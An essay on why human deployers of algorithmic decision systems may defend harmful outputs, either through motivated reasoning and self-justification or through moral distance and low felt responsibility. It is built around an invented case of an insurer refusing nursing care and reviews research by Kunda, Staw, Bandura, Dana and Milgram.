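# Motivated reasoning and moral distance in algorithmic decisions, and whether accountability and independent human reasons help

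## Who deploys algorithmic decisions, and what they answer for

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that an organisation bases, wholly or in part, on the output of a computer program, such as a score, ranking or forecast. Welfare offices use these outputs to select claims for fraud checks, banks use them to assess loan applications, and employers use them to assess job applications. Some American judges see a risk score before they set bail. People are usually involved as well. They choose the program and decide how much its output should count, and often someone signs the decision. Lawmakers have emphasised the role of the person who signs. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find the same emphasis in the EU's data protection law and in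 Canada's directive on automated decisions.

A *deployer* is anyone, from an executive to a caseworker, who chooses, configures or runs an algorithm that makes decisions about other people, or who signs off on those decisions. The *affected person* is the one the decision is about.

### A refusal of care

The following case and its figures are invented. A health insurer pays for nursing care after a hospital stay. An 81-year-old woman breaks her hip, has surgery and moves to a nursing facility. The insurer's model compares her age, diagnosis and home situation with those of past patients and forecasts that she will stay 17 days. On day 16 her doctor asks for two more weeks because the patient cannot yet get from bed to chair without help. A physician who reviews requests for the insurer sees the forecast at the top of her screen and signs a refusal. She has about twelve minutes for each of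 the forty requests she must clear that day.

| Person | Knows | Controls | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's engineer | How far the forecasts miss, and for which groups of patients | What data the model uses and which errors its training penalises | A renewed contract |
| Executive who buys the model | Spending per patient, and the vendor's pitch | Whether the insurer uses the model, and for what | Lower costs, and credit for the purchase |
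| Manager who sets the quota | How often each reviewer departs from the forecast | The caseload, and a rule that at most 3 requests in 100 may end in extra days | A team on target |
| Reviewer | The patient's chart, if she opens it | The signature | Time, and a good appraisal |
| Patient | That she cannot stand up alone | Whether to appeal | Nothing; she loses the care |

An *override* is a human decision that departs from the algorithm's output, so the manager's quota caps overrides in the patient's favour but not those that cut days.

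Sterz and colleagues name four conditions for a person who oversees a system to be able to reduce the risk it poses. The overseer needs causal power (an action that would avert the harm), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see that the harm is coming and what would avert it), self-control (the freedom and attention to carry the action through) and fitting intentions. On their account, the first three together suffice for moral responsibility. An overseer who meets those three but does not care about patients is therefore morally responsible but ineffective at reducing risk.

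Sterz and colleagues wrote about overseers, but the same questions apply to everyone in the table. The engineer knows the error rates but never sees a patient's chart. The executive could withdraw the model tomorrow but has not heard of this patient. Only the reviewer can compare the forecast with the chart, and she has twelve minutes to do it and a quota on overrides. If the insurer's software returned every override above the quota as a refusal, her override button would be what they call a pseudo-option, which appears to give her influence but changes nothing.

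*Moral distance* is separation from the people a decision affects that weakens concern for them. They can be distant in space, time or organisation, or because of how they are described. The engineer finished the model a year before the fall and knows patients as rows of data. The executive is separated from patients by several layers of management. The reviewer is closest, but even she knows the patient only through a file.

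### Three ways to arrive at the same signature

The signed refusal does not show why the reviewer signed it. The simplest explanation is that she did not check the forecast. *Automation bias* is following an automated output, or failing to look further, despite contrary evidence, and it requires no motive. The forecast is on the screen, it is usually about right, and she has thirty-nine other files waiting. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of studies of automated and decision-support systems, found that complacency occurs when people handle several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A reviewer in this state would sign an over-generous forecast just as readily.

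The reviewer may also have failed to see because she did not want to. *Motivated reasoning* is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish for a particular answer. People who want a particular answer still try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, but their wish affects which memories and rules come to mind. They have an "illusion of objectivity" because they do not notice that they have searched only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had had a different goal. For example, the reviewer remembers the hip patients who did well at home after two weeks, but does not think of the ones who fell on their second night home.

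On this account, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find respectable support for it. A chart that records three failed attempts to stand makes a refusal hard to justify. The forecast makes a refusal easier to justify because it is scientific-looking evidence that the reviewer did not have to make up.

She may simply want to stay within the quota. Her motive may also be *identity protection*, motivated reasoning that guards one's standing as a good, competent or loyal member of a group. She thinks of herself as a careful doctor, and if today's forecast is badly wrong, some of the last two hundred she signed may have been wrong too. The executive who championed the purchase has even more to protect. A related idea is *moral disengagement*, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people avoid blaming themselves while doing harm. Calling the refusal a "length-of-stay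 alignment" would be an example.

*Selective adherence* means following algorithmic advice more when it agrees with what one already believes. It can look like motivated reasoning even when no motive is involved. Suppose the reviewer has honestly concluded, from ten years of charts, that nursing facilities keep patients too long. She will trust forecasts of short stays more than forecasts of long ones, even if she has no wish for either result. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives, since the self-serving conclusion might simply have been more plausible given what people already believed.

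The remaining explanation is that the reviewer does not feel the decision is hers to make. *Felt responsibility* is how far a person regards an outcome as their own doing. This reviewer has read the chart and thinks the patient needs another ten days, so she is not deceiving herself about the patient. She signs anyway because, as she sees it, the model produced the number, the company adopted the model, and her signature is a formality.

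### What would tell them apart

The insurer's computer logs are not enough to tell which of the three explanations is right. An unopened chart is consistent with all of them, since a reviewer who thinks the decision is not hers also has little reason to read the chart. Changing one condition at a time and watching what the reviewer does is more informative.

One way to test for a motive is to remove it and see whether the behaviour stops. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) did this with decisions about money rather than patients. Participants chose between two ways of dividing a sum, and could either reveal one hidden payoff or leave it hidden. In one version they divided the money between themselves and a charity, so ignorance could serve as an excuse for taking more. In another they divided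 it between two charities, which removed the selfish motive but left an awkward choice between a fair split and an efficient one. In a further version one option was better, which left inattention as the plausible reason for not looking.

When their own money was at stake, 22.5% of participants left the payoff hidden, compared with 20.4% when the trade-off was between two charities and 13.5% when there was nothing to trade off. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Because the same people went through every version, the researchers could also sort them by pattern. Of the choices to stay ignorant when the participant's own money was at stake, 40.8% came from people who stayed ignorant only then, 18.9% from people who did so whenever there was a trade-off, and 33.3% from people who did so in every version. The 40.8% probably overstates self-deception, because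 43% of the people with that pattern also took the selfish option when they could see every payoff, so they didn't need ignorance as an excuse.

Earlier work also suggests that people avoid information for reasons other than protecting their image. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023), with 6,421 subjects, compared the usual set-up with control conditions in which avoiding information could not protect anyone's image. Image concerns drove some of the avoidance, but substantially less than one might have expected. In an earlier working paper from the same project, with 4,626 subjects, Exley and Kessler reported that 66% to 81% of the avoidance remained when image concerns could not explain it, and they listed laziness, inattention and confusion among the other causes. Both studies used money games with no algorithm or manager, so the percentages do not transfer to an insurer.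 But an insurer's reviewer who did not look at the information may also have been inattentive or confused, rather than trying to protect their image.

The insurer could run its own test by suspending the quota for half of its reviewers for a month. If those reviewers still don't open patients' charts, the quota was not the reason. This test would not detect identity protection, because a reviewer still has a reputation to protect without a quota. To detect that, the insurer could compare how often a reviewer opens the charts of patients whose care she has already refused and of patients who are new to her.

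Seeded cases come at the problem from another side. The insurer slips into the queue some files for which a panel of doctors has already agreed the right number of days. In some the forecast is too short, in some too long, and in some correct. Signal detection theory then separates two quantities that a plain error rate mixes together: sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer tells wrong forecasts from right ones, and the criterion, which is how much evidence she demands before she acts. Let *H* be the share of wrong forecasts that she overrides, *F* the share of right forecasts that she overrides, and *z* the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

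sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A hypothetical reviewer overrides 5% of the wrong forecasts and 3% of the right ones, whether the errors are too long or too short. Her d′ is about 0.24, close to guessing, and most likely she is not looking at the cases. A second reviewer corrects 69% of the forecasts that are too long, but also cuts 16% of the sound ones. She corrects only 31% of the forecasts that are too short, and extends 2% of the sound ones. Her d′ is roughly 1.5 in both directions, so she can spot both kinds of error equally well. But her criterion is about 0.25 for cutting days and 1.3 for granting them, which means she requires far more evidence to spend the insurer's money than to save it.

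This lopsidedness suggests a motive but does not prove one, because the honest sceptic about nursing facilities would produce the same numbers. Suspending the quota would also help distinguish the two, since it would remove any wish to meet the quota but leave her belief unchanged. The insurer cannot assume that medical training solves the problem either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection to compare two designs of AI support. It reports that designs with identical accuracy can shift the user's threshold differently, and that expertise in the field did not prevent this.

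Seeding works only where there is an agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring tool that invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is numerical evidence of unfairness, but the overseer or a supervisor may have discretion to decide whether the gap is really unfair. That discretion makes it much harder to establish that automation bias swayed the overseer. People can also disagree about how long an 81-year-old needs a nurse, so the insurer could seed only the clear cases and would learn little about the rest.

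Asking a reviewer in confidence, after she has signed, how many days the patient needs can help identify one who saw the error but did not think it was hers to correct. An inattentive reviewer has no real view, a motivated one sincerely defends a number close to 17, and one who feels no responsibility says 27. A reviewer who feels responsible for every refusal but is afraid of losing her job also says 27, but she would start to override once the quota was removed. The reviewer who regards her signature as a formality should respond instead to a form with no forecast filled in as the default, together with a plain statement that the decision is hers.

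### Feeling responsible, taking the blame, paying

Felt responsibility is the reviewer's own sense of being responsible for a decision. Blame comes from other people, such as a patient's daughter who faults the reviewer, the company or "the computer". Legal liability is what a court or regulator can make someone pay or undergo, and it may well fall on the insurer. These often occur separately. A reviewer can lie awake over a refusal that nobody ever questions, and an executive can be sued without feeling responsible. Moral responsibility in the sense of Sterz and colleagues is different again, because it requires the power and knowledge to do otherwise, and the family may blame a reviewer who had neither. So if an experiment found that onlookers blame a doctor less for following a machine, it would not have shown that the doctor feels less responsible.

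*Accountability* is a decision-maker's expectation of having to explain a decision to someone who can reward or punish them. Under *outcome accountability*, the insurer's medical director judges the reviewer by whether the patient was back in hospital within a month. Under *process accountability*, the director judges the reviewer by what they read and how they weighed it, regardless of how the patient fared.

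Suppose the medical director pulls the file. She might find a note that reads "Chart opened 14:02, closed 14:05. Reviewed; agree with forecast," which records only that a human looked. Or she might find that the patient has walked thirty metres with a frame on two successive days, that the wound has closed, and that a daughter trained in transfers is at home. The second record is an *independent justification*, meaning reasons recorded by a human that would still support the decision if the algorithm's output were removed. The first note fails this test because nothing in it supports a refusal once the mention of the forecast is struck out.

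A reviewer can pass the test even if the forecast led her to her decision. She may have seen the 17, decided to refuse, and only then searched the chart for facts to fit, which is the kind of search Kunda describes. Her reasons would stand without the forecast, even though she would never have looked for them without it. They still give the patient and her doctor something to check and dispute. If the patient has not walked thirty metres, she can say so, but she has no way to argue with "agree with forecast".

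One explanation is that deployers defend or excuse such refusals to protect themselves, reasoning toward conclusions that spare their interests and their view of themselves as good and competent people. The other is that distance and unequal power leave deployers with so little sense of having done anything to the patient that they see little to defend. One remedy is to require a named person to give reasons that would support the decision without the algorithm. A rival remedy holds the institution responsible, because the institution, not the reviewer, chose the model, the caseload and the quota. A third remedy makes the algorithm's output the default and restricts overrides, on the view that human discretion introduces more error and prejudice than it removes.

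## The view that people defend an algorithm to protect their self-image

Suppose the insurer's executive learns that the forecasting model he bought has cut short the care of patients who could not yet stand. If he accepts this, he must also accept that he chose badly and that his choice harmed people. On the self-protection view, he will look for reasons to think otherwise, find some, and sincerely believe them. The view draws on several lines of psychological research, most of them older than such systems, and the evidence for them is uneven.

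### A wish needs a respectable case

Kunda argues that people can deceive themselves into believing what they want only if they can find credible support for it. People who want to believe they will succeed academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and may build theories about why their personality suits them to study. A student who had failed every exam would struggle to find such support. Kunda also cites research in which strong arguments persuaded people to accept conclusions they did not want.

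Psychologists disagree about how wanting a particular conclusion affects reasoning. Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues hold that people follow much the same line of reasoning whatever they want, but stop at different points. For example, a reviewer might see a forecast of 17 days, like it and close the file. Kunda allows for this but thinks that people may also consult different beliefs and rules from the start. The reviewer might think about the fifty thousand patients the model has learned from if it forecasts 17 days, but about its inability to examine a patient if it forecasts 40. If Kunda is right, giving the reviewer more time per file will not be enough, because she would spend it applying the wrong rules.

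Work on cheating fits the idea of a limit. In two experiments by Pittarello, Leib and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Ambiguous situations make it easier to justify ethical transgressions*, people cheated in their own favour only when the situation was ambiguous enough for them to justify it.

A reviewer can easily hide behind a numerical score, because it has a record of accuracy and shows no reasoning that a patient could dispute. A reviewer who wrote "I think she will manage" would have to explain why. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials use numbers to make decisions without seeming to decide.

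A score's performance can also usually be described in more than one accurate way. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both claims can be true of the same score. This does not show that Northpointe's reasoning was motivated, but it does show that a deployer who wants to think well of a score can often find a credible statistic to support that view. Some errors are too obvious to defend this way. If a clerk had typed the hip patient's age as 18 instead of 81, hardly anyone would defend the forecast.

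### Loyalty and skill

The Yale law professor Dan Kahan studies what he calls *identity-protective cognition* among citizens who disagree about politics. He argues that one citizen's opinion on gun control changes no law but may lose her friends if it offends them, so she has good reason to believe what they believe. He adds that people who reason well should be better at defending such beliefs, since they can find flaws in unwelcome evidence that others would miss.

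Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), with 1,111 American adults. Each participant read a table of four numbers, which in one version came from a made-up trial of a skin cream. Of the people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The correct answer is that the cream did harm, because 75% of users improved compared with 84% of non-users, although the large 223 makes the cream look good. Another version used the same numbers for crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the labels, so that the answer preferred by each side of the gun-control debate was correct for some participants.

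Participants with better numerical skills did better on the cream problem. On the gun problem, their skill helped them mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate. If this carried over to the insurer, the analysts who evaluate the model would be best able to explain away its errors.

Attempts to replicate the claim about skill have failed or given mixed results. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Even where partisans do read the same table differently, they may not be protecting anything. Someone with long-standing reasons to think that gun bans reduce crime is right to check a table more carefully if it suggests the opposite. Critics raised this objection to motivated reasoning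 in the 1970s, and it applies equally here.

The part about groups is easier to accept than the part about skill, although party politics differs greatly from a software contract. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a paper on how people manage what they know, points out that a person can keep up a biased belief much more easily when all of their peers share it. A team that bought the model together and now evaluates it together is in that position, so anyone on the team who doubts the model also has to doubt their colleagues.

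### Having chosen it

According to Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance* (1957), people feel discomfort when two of their beliefs clash, and they relieve it by changing whichever is easier to change. The executive believes that he is a competent manager, and he is now hearing that he bought a model whose errors deny care to people who need it. He cannot undo the purchase and is unlikely to decide that he is incompetent, but he can decide that the errors are exaggerated.

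Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, applied this idea to business decisions. He asked 240 business students to play the financial officer of a company whose income was falling. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get an extra $10 million. The rest read that someone else had made the choice. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money. They could then divide another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

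Students who had chosen the division themselves and watched it fail gave it a little over $13 million on average. The other three groups averaged between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, since more money might still turn the first decision into a good one. Psychologists call this pattern *escalation of commitment*. At the insurer, it might mean paying to retrain a bad model, or renewing the contract after a bad year in the hope that next year's version will be better.

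Some of the extra money in Staw's study may reflect honest confidence rather than self-protection, because the choosers had picked the division they thought more promising, while the others inherited someone else's pick. But confidence does not explain as well why the choosers gave extra money mainly after bad results.

More seriously, the result does not replicate reliably. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario, in Polish, to a final sample of 365 people, about 50% more than the original. Responsibility for the first choice made no detectable difference (p = 0.83), and neither did its combination with bad results (p = 0.70). Participants gave more money to the division that had done well. Boredom does not seem to explain this, since only 11% took the easy option of splitting the money equally.

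Białek and colleagues changed one part of Staw's procedure. Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, but they left this out because writing might improve people's memory of the information and muddle the result. If writing the justification was what tied Staw's students to their choice, the two findings are compatible. In that case, any rule that makes deployers write down their reasons might leave them more attached to the decision. This is only a conjecture, because neither experiment varied the writing on its own.

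Other replications are inconclusive. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw from a preregistered study, in which the researchers fixed their plan in advance. FORRT's entry for *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, in an online register of replications, lists one failure (the Polish study) and one mixed result.

A central assumption of dissonance theory has a similar problem. The theory's supporters usually hold that people must feel they chose freely before the discomfort sets in. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this in 39 laboratories by asking students to write essays against their own opinions. The students' attitudes moved towards what they had written, but no further when the instructions stressed that students were free to refuse.

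If responsibility does drive escalation, the executive who bought the model should not decide whether to keep it. Dunegan tested this advice in a working organisation instead of a classroom, and found conditional support for separating the person who makes the first decision from the person responsible later. The insurer could easily follow the advice by giving the renewal decision to someone who had no part in the purchase. If the Polish results are right, this would change nothing, but it would do little harm.

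### Eight ways to avoid self-blame

Bandura's theory of moral disengagement starts from the idea that people usually avoid doing wrong because they expect to feel bad about it. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999) describes eight mechanisms that switch off this restraint. The remarks in the table are invented.

| Mechanism | How it works | What a deployer might say |
|---|---|---|
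| Moral justification | The harm serves a worthy purpose | "It is fairer than people." |
| Euphemistic labelling | A mild name covers the harm | "We optimised her discharge date." |
| Advantageous comparison | Something worse makes the harm look small | "Under the old system she'd have waited a month for an answer." |
| Displacement of responsibility | An authority takes the responsibility | "Head office told us to follow the model." |
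| Diffusion of responsibility | So many people took part that nobody did it | "Six teams approved this before it reached me." |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | The person avoids or plays down the results | "Most of them manage perfectly well at home." |
| Dehumanisation | The affected person stops seeming like a person | "She's a high-cost outlier." |
| Attribution of blame | The affected person brought it on herself | "She'd be walking if she had done her exercises." |

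Some of this has experimental support. Bandura, Underwood and Fromson (1975) asked students to set the strength of electric shocks for groups of strangers, who did not actually receive any. Before starting, some students overheard someone describe the group in humane terms, some overheard a degrading description, and the rest heard no description. Students chose stronger shocks when they had heard the group degraded, and when they shared responsibility for the level rather than setting it alone. In much of the later research, people fill in questionnaires about how far they agree with excuses like those in the table, and researchers compare the answers with their conduct. People who agree with more of the excuses tend to behave worse, but this does not show whether the excuse came before the conduct or after it.

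Bandura describes people who would otherwise feel guilty and find a way to avoid it. But the two mechanisms that concern responsibility can also describe someone who never felt responsible, such as a reviewer who regards her signature as a formality and so may have no guilt to avoid.

### When "it is fairer than people" is an excuse

Moral justification differs from the other mechanisms because the deployer may be right. A euphemism hides something, but the claim that an algorithm "is fairer than people" will be true for some systems, and the claim that "it saves money for those in need" is sometimes true too. An executive who makes either claim can think of himself as a reformer. If someone brings up an individual patient, he can answer that helping her would mean going back to a system that treats other patients worse.

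It helps to ask first whether the claim is true, since this does not require reading anyone's mind. "Fairer than people" leaves out which people, by what measure and on which cases. Suppose a panel of doctors agrees on the right length of stay for a large set of past patients, half of whom live alone. The insurer compares the model with reviewers who work without it:

| | Share of patients living alone who get too few days | Share of other patients who get too few days | Overall |
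|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 16% | 6% | 11% |
| Reviewers without the model | 14% | 12% | 13% |

In this invented example, the model makes fewer harmful errors than the reviewers, but it spreads them less evenly, and patients who live alone are worse off with it. The executive can truthfully say the model is more accurate than people. If he then says it is fairer, he is making a different claim, which is false by this measure, and he may well not notice that he has changed claims.

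The claim about money is easier to check, because the insurer's accounts will show where the savings went. If the refusals save $9 million, that money either paid for other patients' care or went into profits. If it went into profits, the claim is false, even if the executive sincerely believes it.

The claim is also an excuse if the executive would not make it when it worked against him. The insurer's quota on overrides can test this, because it caps only the overrides that grant days. Someone who thought human departures from the model were unfair would also want to cap those that take days away. An executive who calls the model fairer than people but defends this quota is relying on something other than fairness.

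The insurer could test this in an experiment by giving its managers copies of a model's evaluation. Every copy would report the same accuracy and the same spread of errors across groups, but in half of them the model would lengthen stays on balance, and in the other half it would shorten them. If the managers call the model fair only when it shortens stays and saves money, their interest is shaping their judgment. A simpler check is to ask the executive, before an audit begins, which result would lead him to drop the model. If he cannot name one, or names one and then explains it away when it occurs, he is using fairness as an excuse.

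The date on which a reason first appears is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning, because people do discover real merits in things they bought for other reasons. If the purchase file lists only savings, and "fairness" first comes up a week after a newspaper story about refused patients, the timing is suspicious but doesn't show that the reason is insincere.

These checks on the executive's sincerity cannot settle whether the model is fair. Since people need respectable support for what they want to believe, as Kunda argued, a true claim makes a particularly good excuse. The executive could have bought the model to cut costs, used fairness as a cover, and still be right that it is fairer than the reviewers. A sincere reformer can also be wrong. For the patient, it matters most whether the claim is true. The executive's motive helps predict what he will do when the evidence turns against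 the model, because someone who cared about fairness would change his mind.

### Not asking

A deployer can also avoid having to excuse a harm by never finding out about it. The best-known experiment on this is in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), which uses a version of the dictator game, where one player decides how much money both players get. In the plain version, option A paid the chooser $6 and the other player $1, and option B paid them $5 each. 74% of choosers picked B, the fair option.

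In the second version, the chooser still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but could not see what the other player would get. A coin flip had determined whether the payments were the same as in the first version or the other player's amounts were switched, so that A was better for both. The chooser could find out for free by clicking a button. When the payments were the same as in the first version, only 37% chose the fair option.

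The difference came largely from people who did not click to see the other person's payment. About half of the choosers did not, and where the interests conflicted, all of them took the $6. Of those who clicked, 75% chose fairly, about the same share as in the plain version. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people who behave fairly do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. With the payments hidden, they could take the extra dollar without seeing themselves as someone who took $4 from another person.

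Clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, so some choosers may not have bothered. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?*, removed this explanation by replacing the button with two paper folders, one that revealed the other player's payment and one that did not. Every chooser had to open one, and the researchers could not tell who had chosen what. The share who chose fairly fell from 78% to 22%. But only half of the 54 students were choosers, and they were spread over several conditions, so each percentage is based on a handful of people. The results also differed from those of the original study in that 60% of those who looked and found a conflict took the selfish option anyway.

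*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled a much larger body of data, 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, and found a smaller effect. On average, 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had. The option to remain ignorant lowered altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points, less than half of the 37-point drop in the original experiment. Exley and Kessler's control conditions also showed that some of the avoidance does not protect anyone's self-image.

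People who deploy an algorithm can avoid information in much the same way. The executive never asks what happened to patients after the refusals, so he can go on thinking that most of them did well. The engineer does not examine the errors separately for patients who live alone. Avoidance is easier to excuse in an organisation than in the laboratory, because pressing the button was free but an audit costs money and staff time. An executive who turns down an audit can point to the expense, which makes it harder for an observer to tell whether he is saving money or avoiding the results.

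Pressing deployers harder on the morality of their decisions could make things worse. In separate work on reducing wilful ignorance, Vu suggests that moralistic language threatens people's self-image and so gives them more reason to avoid learning the consequences of their decisions. She says this still needs systematic testing. If she is right, sending the executive a monthly report on refused patients would do more good than appealing to his conscience, because he would not have to choose to seek out the information.

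### How far this reaches deployers

Hardly any of this research involved an algorithm. Participants divided hypothetical budgets or a few real dollars, or read tables about handguns. None had bought a system or had a career that depended on one. The researchers also inferred motives from behavior, which usually has other explanations.

The link between executives' pay and product recalls is weak evidence of motivated reasoning. Beasley, in *Four Ways to Avoid the Pitfalls of Motivated Moral Reasoning*, describes work by Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, who found more product recalls at companies whose chief executives received much of their pay in stock options. Beasley thinks these executives probably did not choose to endanger customers and instead rationalised one risky decision after another. That may be true, but stock options reward risk, and an executive who knowingly took those risks would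 produce the same recalls. Companies that grant many options may also differ from others in ways unrelated to how anyone reasons.

Defenders of the view can reply that the better experiments manipulated conditions as well as observing behavior. Dana and colleagues kept the chooser's own payments fixed and varied only whether the chooser had to know the other player's payments. Staw varied who had made the first decision and kept the company's figures the same. When conduct changes along with the person's stake in the answer, a motive becomes a more plausible explanation, although the failed replications show that conduct does not always change. Kunda argued that the dispute over motives had dragged on because researchers had neglected the mechanism. The mechanism she proposed, a biased search through memory for support, is not specific to exam results or any other subject, so it would probably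 also operate when people judge software.

Some research does involve algorithms, including experiments on self-serving blame of AI and on cheating through machines. Repeating Staw's experiment with a model in place of the failing division would test this view more directly. Some participants would choose the model, others would inherit it, and all would then read the same report of its errors. If the view is right, those who chose the model should find more fault with the report than those who inherited it.

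The view also fits some deployers better than others, because it applies only to people who feel that the algorithm's failures reflect on them. An executive who championed the purchase or an engineer who built the model has good reason to feel this. A reviewer who signs forty decisions a day may see the forecast as the company's responsibility, and might even be relieved to learn that the model was worthless.

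## The view that distance and unequal power lower felt responsibility

A reviewer who would be relieved to learn that the model was worthless has no wish to defend it. On the situational view, she signs because almost nothing in her work makes her feel that she is doing something to a person. She sees only the patient's file, and the patient cannot answer back. Other people chose the model, the caseload and the quota. She might be a kind person who would help the patient if they met, and most kind people in her job would sign too.

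Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023), in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, distinguish moral distance from moral disengagement. They describe moral distance as an actual gap that keeps a person from understanding the whole moral situation, and disengagement as something people persuade themselves into.

### Milgram's learner, near and far

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who ran his obedience experiments in 1961 and 1962, nearly all of them at Yale. Volunteers played a "teacher" who tested a "learner" and gave him a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer. If they hesitated, an experimenter told them to continue. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) reported that 26 of 40 volunteers went up to the maximum of 450 volts.

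Milgram then moved the learner closer. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, assembled the results of his conditions, using the original records at Yale:

| Where the learner was | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Next room, no cries | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Next room, cries audible | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Beside the volunteer, who held his hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
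| Next room, cries audible, someone else giving the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

In the last condition, the volunteer only read out the test questions, while an accomplice of Milgram's, posing as another volunteer, gave the shocks. This condition is the most like an algorithmic decision, in which the engineer and the executive each contribute a part and someone else signs, yet Haslam and colleagues found it in none of the ten textbooks they checked. But the accomplice also set an example by carrying on, so the volunteer's smaller part in the act may not explain all of the extra obedience.

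Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 conditions with 740 volunteers to see which features mattered after controlling for the others. Obedience was lower when the learner was nearer, when the volunteer gave the shocks in person and when the learner was a friend or relative. Only 3 of 20 volunteers went to 450 volts when they knew the learner.

Distance led to little harm without pressure from an authority. When the experimenter let volunteers choose the voltage themselves, 1 of 40 went to the maximum, although the learner was still in the next room. When the experimenter gave his instructions and then left, 9 of 40 did so in one version and 15 of 40 in another. Haslam and colleagues concluded that factors involving the experimenter and factors involving the learner predicted obedience about equally well. By the same reasoning, the patient's absence at the insurer would matter mainly because a manager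 is pressing for refusals.

Milgram ran his conditions one after another without randomly assigning people to them, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Doliński and Grzyb (2024) used random assignment in a shorter version that stopped at 150 volts. According to SWPS University, where both work, they assigned 160 people to four arrangements of the rooms. With the learner in the same room, 57 of 80 people followed every instruction, compared with 70 of 80 when he was elsewhere. The experimenter's presence increased obedience, with about 86% obeying fully when he was in the room and 74% when he was not. Being close to the learner still reduced obedience, but by less than in Milgram's study, and most people obeyed even with the learner beside them. The early cut-off may explain part of this, since many of Milgram's volunteers refused only later.

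### Did they believe it, and did they feel responsible?

Some of Milgram's volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* reanalyzed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant and found that in 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts. Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris question how much this matters. They write in *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, in Scientific American, that obedient and disobedient volunteers reported very similar levels of belief.

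Hollander and Turowetz listened to interviews that Milgram's team had conducted with 46 volunteers who obeyed and 45 who refused. The Psychologist reports that the most common reason the obedient volunteers gave was that the learner had not really been harmed, which 72% of them said at least once. Just under 60% said they had been following instructions.

It is easier to doubt the pain of a man behind a wall than of a man whose hand you are holding down. So distance could have affected the volunteers in these experiments partly by giving them less evidence of harm, rather than by making them care less. The reviewer is in a similar position, since a file that ends on day 16 gives her no reason to think that anything bad happened on day 20. If she lacks evidence rather than concern, a report on what happened to her patients might help as much as meeting them. But the volunteers gave their reasons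 afterwards, when they badly needed a justification, and a supporter of the self-protection view would expect people in that position to come to believe that "he wasn't really hurt".

The recordings do not settle this either. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes Kaposi and Sumeghy's analysis of 136 sessions. Obedient volunteers broke the rules of the supposed memory test in 48.4% of the shock sequences, most often by reading the next question aloud while the learner was screaming. Volunteers who later refused to continue broke the rules in 30.6% of the sequences they completed. The volunteers may have read over the screams to shut the learner out, which would mean they were adding to the distance themselves. They may also have been panicking, and the researchers acknowledge that the tapes are not direct evidence of motives.

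Obedience also does not show that people feel less responsible. Milgram thought his volunteers entered an "agentic state" in which they saw themselves as instruments of the experimenter, but Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* points out that he had no independent evidence of this shift. When he asked volunteers to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering, those who had refused assigned most of it to themselves. Those who had fully obeyed assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) reports these figures and adds that people may have blamed themselves more in hindsight than when they pressed the switch.

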